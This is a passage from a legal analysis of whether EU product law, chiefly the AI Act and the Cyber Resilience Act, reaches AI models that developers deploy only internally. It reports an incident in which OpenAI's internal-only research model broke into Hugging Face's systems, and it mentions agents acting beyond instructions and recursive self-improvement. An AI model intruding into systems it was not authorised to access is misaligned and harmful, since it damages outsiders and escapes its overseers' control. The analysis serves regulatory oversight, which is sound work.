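# Placing on the market, putting into service and internal AI deployment in EU product law

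## When EU product rules start to apply, and what internal deployment is

European Union product law sets safety and other requirements for goods on sale in the EU, from toys and lifts to radio equipment and, since 2024, artificial intelligence. Under most of these laws, a company's duties fall due only when it first supplies a product on the EU market, which is legally called "placing on the market". The company can design, build and test the product for years before then. Some of the laws also apply when someone first uses a product in the EU, whether or not anyone sold it. This is called "putting into service".

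The companies that build the most capable AI models use them internally before release, sometimes for months, and may never release some of them. This departs from the order of events that EU product rules presuppose. Four EU laws could in principle apply to the practice. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and the most versatile of the models inside them. The Cyber Resilience Act, also of 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software. The General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 covers consumer products, and the Product Liability Directive of 2024 lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products. Nobody has settled whether these laws apply to a model that never leaves the company that made it. In the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) calls this an open question for the AI Act.

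### The framework behind the laws

EU product law grew out of trade policy. It began with the "Old Approach", according to the European Commission's non-binding manual, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). Old Approach laws spelled out every technical detail of a product and, until 1986, needed a unanimous vote. In 1979, in *Cassis de Dijon*, a case about a French blackcurrant liqueur, the Court of Justice held that a product lawfully on sale in one member state should in principle move freely to the others. A state could keep it out only for a legitimate public interest and by proportionate means. In 1985 the Council of Ministers based a new way of legislating on this principle, called the New Approach. An EU law would state only the essential requirements for a type of product, standards bodies would supply the technical detail, and a product that met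 the requirements could circulate throughout the EU. The Commission counts about 27 New Approach directives and about 700 Old Approach ones.

The EU completed this pattern of product law in July 2008, when it adopted the New Legislative Framework. One of the framework's two acts, Regulation 765/2008, binds governments and companies directly. It covers accreditation, the official recognition that a testing body is competent, and the CE marking, by which a maker declares that a product meets EU requirements. It also had rules on market surveillance, the checks national authorities carry out on products that have reached the market. Regulation 2019/1020 replaced those rules in July 2021 and now covers some 70 product laws.

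The other act, *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), sets out model definitions and duties for later laws to copy. The Decision has no addressees, so its wording binds no one until a later law adopts it. The European Parliament and the Council called their promise to use it a "clear political commitment", but they kept the freedom to depart from it where the features of a sector justify that.

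Duties begin at market entry partly because of the EU's legal power to act. Parliament and the Council based the 2008 Decision on Article 95 of the EC Treaty, now Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to align national laws so that the internal market works. Differing national rules obstruct trade when a product is about to cross a border, but they don't obstruct it when a machine stays in its maker's workshop. The European Commission itself describes placing on the market as "traditional free movement of goods language". This explains why EU product laws are usually drafted this way, but it doesn't prevent lawmakers from going further. The Commission names machinery, measuring instruments and civil explosives as fields where EU law already covers products that a company makes for itself.

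The other reason is practical, since an inspector can check a product against a list of requirements only once it is finished. DG GROW's *Blue Guide* (2024), a slide deck from the Commission department for the internal market, accordingly lists finished products among the things the rules cover. According to the Commission, no one can place a product on the market before its manufacture is complete, and an offer to build something later to a customer's specification does not count as placing it on the market.

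Before first supplying a product, the maker must design it to the essential requirements, assess the risks, carry out the conformity assessment (the procedure for demonstrating that a product meets the requirements), sign a declaration, affix the CE marking and compile a technical file. For simple goods, the maker's own production controls are enough for the conformity assessment. For dangerous or complex goods, an outside body examines the design and the maker's quality system. The legal test is whether the maker has done this work when the product enters the market, so a gap in the file of a product that nobody has supplied does not break any rule.

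Before the 2008 reform, EU product laws concentrated on the first supply of a product. The reform gave importers and distributors duties of their own and made it easier for authorities to trace a faulty product back along the supply chain to its maker. The Commission writes of enforcement over the whole life-cycle of products, but in the general framework that life-cycle begins with supply. The framework has no matching set of duties for a product that its maker uses and never supplies to anyone.

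### Making available, placing on the market, putting into service

Making a product available on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. The European Commission interprets supply as an offer or agreement between at least two natural or legal persons to transfer ownership, possession or another right in a product whose manufacture is complete. Sales, loans, leases and gifts all count, and no physical handover is needed. The Commission excludes transfers of intellectual property rights, which fits software poorly because software companies mostly supply their products by licence.

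Placing a product on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. This applies to each unit separately, even when the units are the same model. If new requirements take effect in March, a unit first sold in April must meet them, even if the maker sold identical units in February.

The maker's location makes no difference. A product made in Ohio must meet the same requirements as one made in Bavaria when it is first supplied in the EU, but a product made in Bavaria solely for export to Ohio need not meet them. For online sales, the rules apply if the seller directs its offer at users in the EU, judged by factors such as delivery areas, languages and means of payment. It is not enough that people in the EU can open the website.

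The Commission also lists products that do not count as placed on the market. They include stock in the manufacturer's own warehouse, prototypes shown at trade fairs under controlled conditions, and pre-production units that the manufacturer hands over for testing. The list also includes products that someone makes for their own use, unless the law in question covers own use. The law firm Cooley, in *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022), noted that another passage of the Commission's guide appears to conflict with this last exclusion.

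Putting into service is separate from placing on the market. In the Commission's general account, it happens when the end user first uses a product in the EU for its intended purpose. If an employer provides the product for employees, their first use counts. The concept matters for lifts, machinery, radio equipment, measuring instruments and medical devices, among others. Some of these products, such as lifts, are complete only once an installer has assembled them on site, and are hard to inspect before then. Others may never be sold. If the maker has already placed a product on the market, the Commission sees little need to check it again at first use, unless assembly, storage or transport could have affected whether it complies.

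The 2008 template does not include putting into service as an event or among the 17 model definitions that the European Parliament and Council gave it. Those definitions include making available, placing on the market, manufacturer, importer, distributor, recall and CE marking. The template defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, or has it made, "and markets that product under his name or trademark", so a company that builds a machine and keeps it is not a manufacturer in the template's sense. The main duty applies to manufacturers "when placing their products on the market", and the duty to correct or recall a faulty product also concerns products they have placed on the market.

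A law that copies the template therefore applies from market entry by default, and lawmakers who want it to apply from first use must say so in the text. Many laws do, including those on lifts and medical devices, but each words it differently. The European Commission warns that the meaning of "putting into service" may differ from law to law, so its meaning for lifts may not carry over to AI.

### How the four laws relate to the framework

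Only two of the four laws are fully built on the framework. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act closely follows the New Approach, with essential requirements, harmonised standards, conformity assessment, CE marking and market surveillance. The Cyber Resilience Act applies the same elements to "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that connect to a device or network.

The AI Act also departs from the template. It applies when an AI system is put into service as well as when one is placed on the market, and its definition of putting into service expressly includes own use. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for first use in the EU, for its intended purpose, either to a deployer or for its own use. The Act also has separate rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, and neither CE marking nor conformity assessment applies to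 those models.

The General Product Safety Regulation is separate from the framework. Like the 2001 directive it replaced, it covers risks from consumer products that no more specific EU law addresses. "Making available" and "placing on the market" have the same meaning in the regulation as in the template, but the regulation does not require CE marking. The Blue Guide does not cover general product safety, for which businesses have separate guidance in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025).

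The Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was at fault. No authority carries out inspections under it. The directive uses the framework's terms to define which products and companies such a claim can cover. It also defines putting into service, but differently from the AI Act. The European Commission said that its predecessor, a 1985 directive, "underpins product safety legislation" by giving producers a reason to comply. The safety laws and the liability law support each other, but a company can owe compensation without having broken a safety rule.

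The Commission last fully revised the Blue Guide in June 2022, before the EU had adopted any of these four laws in their present form, and the guide does not list any of them among the laws it mainly explains. The Commission says that the guide's definitions may be relevant to other laws that use the same concepts, but also that only the text of each law has legal force and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The guide is therefore good evidence of what the standard terms ordinarily mean, but much weaker evidence of the meaning of a term that lawmakers rewrote for the AI Act.

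### Models, systems, providers and deployers

The AI Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems, although people often treat them as the same thing. An AI model is the trained component, a large set of numerical parameters that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system combines a model with an interface, tools and permissions. A chatbot is a system, and so is a program that uses the same model to read a company's code, propose changes and run the tests. One model can be part of many systems, only some of which may be on sale.

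A general-purpose AI model is a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. The large language models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the standard examples. The distinction between model and system matters for internal use because the AI Act's definition of putting into service covers only systems.

Under the Act, a provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer, and the software company that built it is the provider. One company can be both. AI companies use "deploy" more loosely than the Act does. As Pistillo points out, what the industry means by internal deployment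 is generally broader than what the Act means by a deployer.

### Internal deployment and its scale

Internal deployment is a developer's operational use of a model or system that only the developer can access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from external deployment, which gives customers or the public access, and from development, in which a tool exists but does no work yet. An internally deployed system is already "performing tasks, and generating value" for the company that made it. Internal deployment can be temporary or permanent. Pistillo adds that the system can work in personnel, legal or research departments, and that its autonomy can range from doing small self-contained jobs to running large parts of a company's workflow.

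Definitions of internal deployment differ on whether outsiders may have access. Meta limits the term to models available only to its own personnel, according to Pistillo's survey of usage, while other writers would still call a model internal if the company gave a few outside experts access. The narrower definition is a clearer test case for EU law, because once outsiders have access, someone can argue that the company has supplied the model to another person and that the ordinary rules on making available apply.

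Internal versions are often different products from the ones customers get. Kwon and Casper describe frontier companies using "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research and development. A company may also give an internal system permissions it would never give a public chatbot, such as reading proprietary code, writing to experimental code or launching the training of another model. Employees with the right access can rewrite the system's instructions. These differences make sense for the company, which knows its users and controls the environment, but they also mean that a safety assessment of the public version may be of little use in judging the internal one.

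Developers' documents show that internal use before release is routine. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release in 2023. Pistillo found similar statements in more recent system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside a model. Anthropic wrote that it had put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to provisional internal use during late-stage training, with "increasingly broad uptake as time went on", and that it had made substantial use of versions of Opus 4.7 before deploying it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a pre-final version. These statements don't measure how far ahead a company's internal models are of its released ones, but they show that working use can begin before training ends. This is awkward for EU product law, which starts to apply only once manufacture is finished.

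The internal use that attracts most attention is AI research, in which a company uses its current models to help design, train or test the next ones. Kwon and Casper cite a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code. That figure is a poor measure of how much of the research AI does, because someone still has to decide what to build. In documents that Pistillo cites, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, could not fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. But the company thought it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it act, were not very far from being able to.

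OpenAI is on a similar course. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. All of these statements come from the companies themselves, and Kwon and Casper complain that regulators have no independent way to learn what systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do or how staff use them. Unlike a public release, internal use produces no user reports, press coverage or outside research unless something goes wrong.

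In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which stated that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

The incident is strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its developer sells access to it. It is weaker evidence about internal deployment in the strict sense, because "internal-only" describes who had access to the model, not what the company was using it for. If OpenAI was still building or testing the model, the model was in development under Kwon and Casper's definition. A lawyer for the company would argue early on that a rule limited to operational use did not cover the model, and anyone writing or enforcing such a rule would need to deal with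 that argument.

Internal AI systems also fit product law poorly in a plainer way. Kwon and Casper argue that AI rules have inherited assumptions from product markets: that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from use by outsiders, and that duties attach at market entry. An internal system has no release dates to force a pause, so its developers can retrain it, connect it to new tools and widen its permissions from week to week. According to the European Commission, a software update can turn an old product into a new one, which needs a fresh conformity assessment, if it alters the product's functions in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee and if it changes the hazard or raises the risk. But someone must also make the changed product available, or put it into service where the law in question covers that. For a system that is only used internally,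 this again raises the question of which event makes the rules apply.

### An example

In a hypothetical case, a US company trains a general-purpose AI model and does not release it. The company builds an agent on top of the model. The agent writes code, runs experiments and reports the results, and it has access to the company's code and computing cluster. Engineers in California and in the company's Dublin office use the agent every day. Customers cannot access the model or the agent, and the company has no date for releasing either.

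The agent is an AI system that contains a general-purpose AI model. The work in Dublin makes EU law relevant. On the conventional reading, the company has not placed anything on the EU market, because it has not supplied anything to anyone else. But the Dublin engineers' first use of the agent for work resembles the Commission's general description of putting into service, since an employer has provided a product for its employees to use. Whether this has any legal effect depends on whether the law in question covers putting into service, and whether it applies to the agent, the model or both.

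The conventional reading might not hold if the Dublin engineers work for an Irish subsidiary rather than the US parent. The two companies are separate legal persons, so an agreement that gives the subsidiary access to the agent looks more like a supply from one to the other. Many companies are organised this way for tax and employment law reasons unrelated to product safety, and it would be odd if the reach of a safety rule depended on that structure.

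The engineers in California do the same work, but state law there explicitly covers internal deployment. Pistillo notes that Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If the company is large enough, it has that duty whether or not it ever sells the agent.

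## The view that the market trigger leaves internal deployment unregulated

The company in the example at the end of the previous section has supplied nothing to anyone else, so on the simplest reading of EU product law it has no duties. On this view, the gap results from the design of the laws rather than a drafting error, because duties that begin with supply cannot apply to a model that nobody supplies, no matter how capable it is or how much work it does.

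Kwon and Casper give the fullest account of the problem, but their conclusion about the AI Act is milder than this view. They did not examine the Cyber Resilience Act or the General Product Safety Regulation, which support the view much better than the AI Act does.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the AI Act and its Code of Practice with state laws in California and New York and with a federal bill in the US Senate. They found three weaknesses in all of them: unclear scope, compliance checks tied to a single point in time, and regulators who cannot find out what companies run internally.

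When a rule's scope is unclear, a company can plausibly argue that the rule doesn't apply to it. The scope may be unclear because a research exemption has vague limits, or because deployment is defined as release to outsiders. For example, if a model helps to design its successor, the company can call the work research while relying on the model every day. Kwon and Casper regard key boundaries in the EU rules as untested. They also point out that companies signing the Code of Practice define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. This discretion may let a company describe internal use as a low-risk setting and apply weaker safeguards there, but it doesn't let the company decide whether the Act covers its model.

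One-off checks suit released software better than internal systems, because customers' need for compatibility keeps released versions fairly stable. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March its capabilities may be substantially different, although no single change was large enough to report. A company can also split one assessed system into several variants that then develop separately.

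Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider of one of the most capable general-purpose models must update its safety report when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it has gained tools or uses more computing power when it runs. This deals with changes to a model better than a fixed timetable would. But the provider judges whether a change is material, and no one outside the company routinely checks that judgement.

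Regulators' lack of information is partly circular. To know whether a law covers a company's internal model, an authority needs facts such as the computing power used to train the model, its capabilities and its uses. Kwon and Casper argue that the authority often cannot demand those facts until it has established that the law applies. In the EU, a signatory of the Code must give the regulator a detailed report on a model when it places that model on the market. For a model that stays internal, the main document is the company's general safety framework, described in the Code as a "high-level description" of its processes. The Code's duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life. If an internal model is within the Act's scope at all, a regulator might therefore see the company's policy and later its accident report, but little about the model in between.

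Of the three weaknesses, only unclear scope concerns the market trigger itself. If the EU extended every duty to internal use, companies would still change their systems between checks, and authorities would still depend on companies to learn which systems exist. These two weaknesses are therefore better evidence that market-style supervision would work badly inside a company than that the law currently does not cover internal deployment.

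Kwon and Casper attribute all three to the assumptions that AI rules inherited from product markets. That explanation fits the AI Act but is less convincing in general. The US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes from a legal system without CE marking or the New Legislative Framework, yet it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Its ban on non-compliant deployment therefore does not apply to a model that never leaves the developer's custody. The similarity to the EU trigger suggests that the bill's drafters also had practical reasons for their choice.

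Kwon and Casper do not claim that the AI Act leaves internal deployment unregulated. They read "own use" as suggesting that deploying an AI system internally in the EU triggers the Act, and they consider the exemption for scientific research narrow. Although the Act has a separate trigger for models, they also expect it to cover most models in operational internal use, because companies usually build them into systems.

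### The Cyber Resilience Act and software for own use

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, has no equivalent of the AI Act's wording on own use. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that, under Article 2(1), the Act applies only to products with digital elements that are made available on the market and whose intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network.

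The example agent clearly has the connection, since it launches jobs on a computing cluster. It may well count as a product, because the Act's definition includes software without hardware. But the company has not made the agent available on the market, so the Act does not apply.

In the January 2026 version of the FAQs, the Commission's staff repeated the Blue Guide's exclusion of products made for own use and added that the Cyber Resilience Act makes no exception to it. They gave the example of tools that a manufacturer develops for its own development and configuration work, which are outside the Act unless the manufacturer also markets them as separate products. This is close to the case of the coding agent, which is also a development tool. *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*, by the law firm CMS, likewise puts software that a company's IT team builds purely for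 internal use outside the Act.

The FAQs have limited authority. They carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the Commission's official position, and they are a working text, which the Commission updated again on 2 July 2026 according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, in *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The legislation gives firmer support for the same reading. Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act within months of each other in 2024 and included own use only in the AI Act, which is unlikely to be an oversight.

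The Commission's formal guidance of 27 July 2026, also non-binding, narrows the Act further. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), explains that a product is within scope only if users can download, install or otherwise receive it and then operate it on their side. According to the guidance, as quoted in Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* (2026), "software that executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user" is not a product for that reason alone. A company that sells access to a model through a website is therefore generally outside the Act. For such a service, the gap comes from the definition of a product, and releasing the model to paying customers would not close it.

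The same point matters if the Dublin engineers work for an Irish subsidiary. If the agent runs on servers in California and the engineers open it in a browser, the parent has given them access to remote software rather than supplied them with a product. If they install a local program that runs the agent, an authority could argue that the parent has supplied a product. The parent would probably answer that sharing a tool within a corporate group isn't a commercial supply.

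If the company sold the agent as a program for developers to install, the Act would require it to assess the agent's cybersecurity risks, meet the essential requirements and complete a conformity assessment. The company would normally have to deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years. Once it learned that attackers were exploiting one, it would have 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of these duties would apply while the company kept the same program for its own staff, even if it gave the program wider permissions.

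The Act entered into force in December 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and the main obligations will apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties also cover products placed on the market before that December date, but the Act's other requirements apply to those products only if someone substantially modifies them after it.

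Releasing one version of a model would not necessarily bring the internal version within the Act. Orrick reports that the guidance treats software variants as distinct products if they differ in their components, configuration or enabled functions. A company might sell a coding agent with strict safeguards and keep a variant that complies with any request and can write to internal systems. By the guidance's reasoning, the sale would place only the customers' variant on the market.

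The rules on test versions have the odd result that a company lending an early version to a few outside testers for a month has more to do under the Act than one whose own staff use an unfinished version every day for a year. Article 4(3) allows a manufacturer to give outsiders unfinished software that does not yet comply, but only for as long as testing requires and with a visible warning. A recital adds that the manufacturer should assess the risks before releasing it.

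Kwon and Casper argue that an internal model may be worth more to thieves than anything its developer has released, while competition discourages the developer from slowing down to protect it. They list measures such as isolated development environments, restricted access and monitoring for insider threats. The Cyber Resilience Act requires none of these for a model that its maker keeps, which is a notable omission for a law about cybersecurity. The Brussels Times reported in *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands* that the Commission cited frontier models with cyber capabilities as a reason for swift implementation when it published its guidance. The Act can make ordinary products harder for such a model to attack, but it does not regulate the model itself until the developer markets it in a form that the Act covers.

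### The General Product Safety Regulation and consumers

The General Product Safety Regulation (Regulation 2023/988) has applied since 13 December 2024. Article 3(1) defines a product as any item supplied or made available, paid or free, "including in the context of providing a service". The item must also be intended for consumers or likely to be used by them under reasonably foreseeable conditions. The regulation's basic rule is that businesses may place or make available on the market only safe products.

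The agent does not meet this definition, because the company has not supplied it to anyone and the engineers use it as employees, not as consumers. The words on foreseeable use don't change this. They deal with products such as professional power tools, which hobbyists also buy, whereas consumers have no similar way to get an agent behind a company login. Even a sale to business customers would not bring the agent within the regulation unless consumers were likely to use it too. An Irish subsidiary makes no difference, because it is not a consumer.

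It is also unclear whether the regulation covers software on its own, because its definition refers to an "item" and, unlike the definition in the Cyber Resilience Act, does not name software. The answer matters for a consumer app, but the agent would be outside the regulation either way.

According to the European Commission, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the cybersecurity of connected consumer products, while the General Product Safety Regulation covers their other risks where no product-specific law does. The two laws fit together fairly well for released products. But both apply only when a product is supplied, so the General Product Safety Regulation does not cover an internal model that the Cyber Resilience Act misses.

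### Internal models behind products on sale

The view that internal models escape these laws is too broad if "internal" includes every model that customers cannot open themselves. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a product as including its "remote data processing solutions", which can cover software that runs on the manufacturer's own servers. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the German security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, sets out three conditions: the processing happens at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed the software or had it developed under its responsibility. The function need not be the product's main one, and a manual alternative does not automatically exclude the processing.

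One of Kwon and Casper's own examples of high-stakes internal use may meet this test. They describe companies using frontier models to moderate content and tune recommendations, and quote Elon Musk's statement that Grok would read every post to match users with content. A social network's phone app is software that users download, and recommending posts is one of its functions, even though users never need to open the model that ranks the posts. If the app cannot recommend posts without a model that its maker developed, the software running the model is probably part of the product, even if the company has never offered the model to anyone.

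The agent in the example is harder to bring into scope this way. According to Orrick, the guidance excludes systems for the manufacturer's own operations, such as personnel systems, customer databases and the automated pipelines that build and test code. An agent that writes code and runs experiments belongs with those pipelines. Products on sale may contain the agent's work, but they can run without it.

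The boundary is less clear if the agent also selects and sends out security updates. Orrick lists the infrastructure for distributing security updates among the excluded systems, but SCHUTZWERK, in a fictional example, treats the manufacturer's update service as part of the product. Both accounts interpret the same guidance and appeared within a day of each other in September 2026. Until an authority takes a position, a company that gives an internal agent this job cannot be sure that the agent is outside the Act.

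The Act also applies indirectly to the agent's work. If the agent inserts a flaw into a program that the company sells, the company is responsible for the flaw as the program's manufacturer and must report it if attackers exploit it. This responsibility gives the company a reason to check what the agent writes, but it does not require the company to assess what the agent might do with its access to the cluster, and it does not cover code that stays inside the company.

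The General Product Safety Regulation can similarly reach an unreleased model through a consumer product. When a business assesses whether a product is safe, the regulation requires it, where relevant, to consider separate items that are meant to determine, change or complete how the product works. If a home device took its instructions from an unreleased model, for example, the business would have to consider dangerous instructions from the model, although the product under assessment would be the device.

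The words "in the context of providing a service" support a weaker argument. They clearly cover a product such as a hairdryer that a hotel provides for its guests, and the regulation's recitals extend this to products to which consumers are directly exposed during a service. A consumer who receives an answer from a company's internal model has received the model's output, but it is doubtful that the company has also made the model available as an item. According to the recitals, the regulation also does not cover services as such.

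These routes can bring a model within EU law without a separate release, but only if the model is connected to something the company supplies, and the duties extend only as far as that connection. For example, the Cyber Resilience Act would require the maker of the social network app to protect the app and the processing behind it against attack. If the same model were also designing its successor elsewhere in the company, the Act would not apply to that work merely because the app was on sale.

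### The case for starting at market entry

The market trigger has a serious defence, supported in part by evidence from Kwon and Casper. Release is an event that outsiders can see. A sale leaves contracts and invoices, so an authority trying to prove a breach can show when the product entered the market and which requirements applied on that date. Internal use may have no equivalent date, because a company can gradually move from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily without anyone deciding to deploy it.

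A company also needs to know when its duties begin. If those duties began with the first internal run, developers might have to complete safety paperwork for software they were still trying to understand, including some they would soon abandon. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a badly drawn rule could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. They also accept that companies have real trade secrets in their models and evaluation methods, and that sharing these with regulators could expose them through leaks or public-records laws.

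Supporters of the market trigger can also argue that product law can leave internal models alone because other EU laws cover what companies do on their own premises. A 1989 directive makes employers responsible for workers' health and safety in every aspect related to their work, including their equipment. The General Data Protection Regulation applies to the use of personal data whether or not the software was for sale. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise serious intentional break-ins to information systems. The NIS 2 directive imposes security duties on organisations in listed sectors, including cloud computing, for their networks and systems rather than the products they sell.

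Those other laws only partly address the risks from the example agent. Workplace law protects the Dublin engineers, but the people at risk from a capable coding agent are more likely to be outside the office. Data protection law applies if the agent handles personal data, which code and experimental results may not contain. Criminal law applies after a break-in, and an offence that requires intention is awkward to apply when no employee told the agent to attack the system. The NIS 2 directive might require the company to secure its cluster if it operates in a listed sector. None of these laws generally requires a developer to find out whether its model has dangerous capabilities before staff start using it.

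Supervision before market entry is also possible. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies submit detailed trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Both arrangements include ways to handle confidential information. Regulators in these cases also have something definite to supervise, because a reactor is at a known site and a drug trial has a protocol and a starting date. A rule for internal AI would need a substitute. Kwon and Casper mention the possibility of imposing duties once the total computing power a model uses in operation passes a limit. Such a limit would be harder for a company to evade than a test based on what it calls research, although computing power may be a poor guide to how dangerous the work is.

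## The view that own use already brings internal AI systems under the AI Act

Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act and the General Product Safety Regulation, the AI Act mentions own use in its definitions. On this view, a developer that makes an AI system available to its own staff in the EU supplies the system for own use and so puts it into service, which is enough for the Act to apply. Pistillo makes the argument in the most detail. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Andrš likewise warned companies that they "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope". Andrš considers this especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because it is often a form of internal deployment.

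### The argument from the definitions

Under Article 2(1)(a), the AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU, wherever the provider is headquartered. The US company with engineers in Dublin is therefore not exempt just because it is American. The rest of the argument depends on four definitions.

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The agent in the example fits this definition. Pistillo notes that the definition does not restrict who provides the inputs or uses the outputs, so a system that only employees can access is still an AI system.

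The company in the example developed the agent, so under Article 3(3) it becomes the agent's provider once it puts the agent into service under its own name or trademark. The company would have a weak case for arguing that an internal tool with only a code name carries nobody's name or trademark, because everyone who uses the tool knows whose it is.

The argument rests mainly on Article 3(11), which defines putting into service as supply for first use, either directly to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The words "in the Union" clearly cover use by engineers working in Dublin. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The company in the example built the agent for its engineers to work with and gave them access to it, so on Pistillo's reading it put the agent into service.

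Article 2(1)(b) could also bring internal systems under the Act, because it covers deployers in the EU. A deployer only has to use a system under its own authority, so this argument doesn't depend on whether the system was supplied. Pistillo suggests that a foreign developer's European staff could themselves be deployers. That seems wrong for ordinary employees, who use the agent under their employer's authority. The company is the more natural deployer, and its Dublin office gives it a presence in the EU. But deployers have different duties from providers under the Act, so this argument can't fully replace the one based on own use.

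Supporters of this view differ in how confident they sound. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, summarised an earlier version of Pistillo's argument in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). The summary calls the matter an open question but also refers to a "clear-cut rule" that making a system available in the EU triggers the Act. "Open question" is the better description, because Pistillo's 2026 chapter concludes only that the Act's wording can reasonably be read to support the view.

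### The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices

The best support from outside the Act comes from the Commission's guidelines on Article 5, published on 4 February 2025. Article 5 bans certain AI systems for manipulation, exploitation, social control and surveillance. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* that the guidelines interpret putting into service as covering both supply to third parties for first use and "in-house development and deployment". Freshfields, another law firm, gives the same account.

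The phrase naturally means that a company puts a system into service when it develops the system in-house and then deploys it there. Read literally, it might suggest that in-house development alone is enough, but that can't be right, because Article 3(11) requires a supply for first use and the Act separately excludes development work before that point.

If in-house deployment did not count as putting a system into service, a public authority could run a banned social scoring system without breaching Article 5, as long as it had written the software itself. Article 5 prohibits placing a banned system on the market, putting it into service or using it. But in a passage that Pistillo quotes, the Commission interprets "use" as use at any time after someone has placed the system on the market or put it into service. The authority would have done neither, so on the Commission's interpretation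 it would not be "using" the system.

*Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines aren't binding. The Commission wrote them to explain a short list of bans, not to settle how the Act treats AI companies' research agents. Still, the Act has only one definition of putting into service, and it would be awkward for the Commission to include in-house deployment when enforcing the bans and exclude it everywhere else. The Commission would probably disagree with a company that relied on the narrower reading.

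### Supplying a system to oneself

In ordinary language, supplying something takes two parties, so a company that builds a tool and uses it itself hasn't obviously supplied it to anyone. A lawyer for the company would make this argument first.

Pistillo answers that the Act leaves "supply" undefined and that it probably means the same as "making available". The EU laws he cites define making available as a kind of supply, which does not show that every supply is a making available. Equating the two terms also puts his argument at risk, because the European Commission's requirement of at least two persons for making available would then apply to supply, and no company could ever supply a system for its own use.

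The wording of Article 3(11) is a better answer. Lawmakers wrote "supply" and "for own use" in the same definition, so they must have thought that a system could be supplied for own use. The general framework also allows for this. In its passage on putting into service, the European Commission gives "products manufactured for own use" as an example of products that enter service without first being placed on the market, provided that the law in question covers own use. The passage doesn't mention a second person.

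A company's best textual argument against the own-use view of supply is not very strong. It keeps the two-person requirement by limiting "own use" to systems that someone else develops for the user. Under Article 3(3), a business is also a provider if it has a system developed for it. When a contractor builds a recruitment tool to order and hands it over, there are two parties, and the customer takes the tool for its own use. But if "own use" covered only such cases, a company could escape the Act by hiring the contractor's programmers and having them write the same tool as employees. Article 3(3) also puts developing a system and having one developed on an equal footing, and the Commission's reference to in-house development is further evidence against the narrow reading.

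Supply is easier to show if the Dublin engineers work for an Irish subsidiary. The subsidiary is a separate legal person that uses the agent under its own authority, so it is a deployer, and the US parent has supplied the agent directly to it. There is then no need to show that the parent supplied itself. It probably doesn't matter whether the engineers install a program or open the agent in a browser, although it did under the Cyber Resilience Act. According to Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines on placing on the market count online access and cloud services as means of supply, and there is no obvious reason to interpret supply more narrowly for putting into service. A corporate group's legal structure therefore affects which half of Article 3(11) of the AI Act applies more than it affects the outcome.

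### The intended purpose of an open-ended agent

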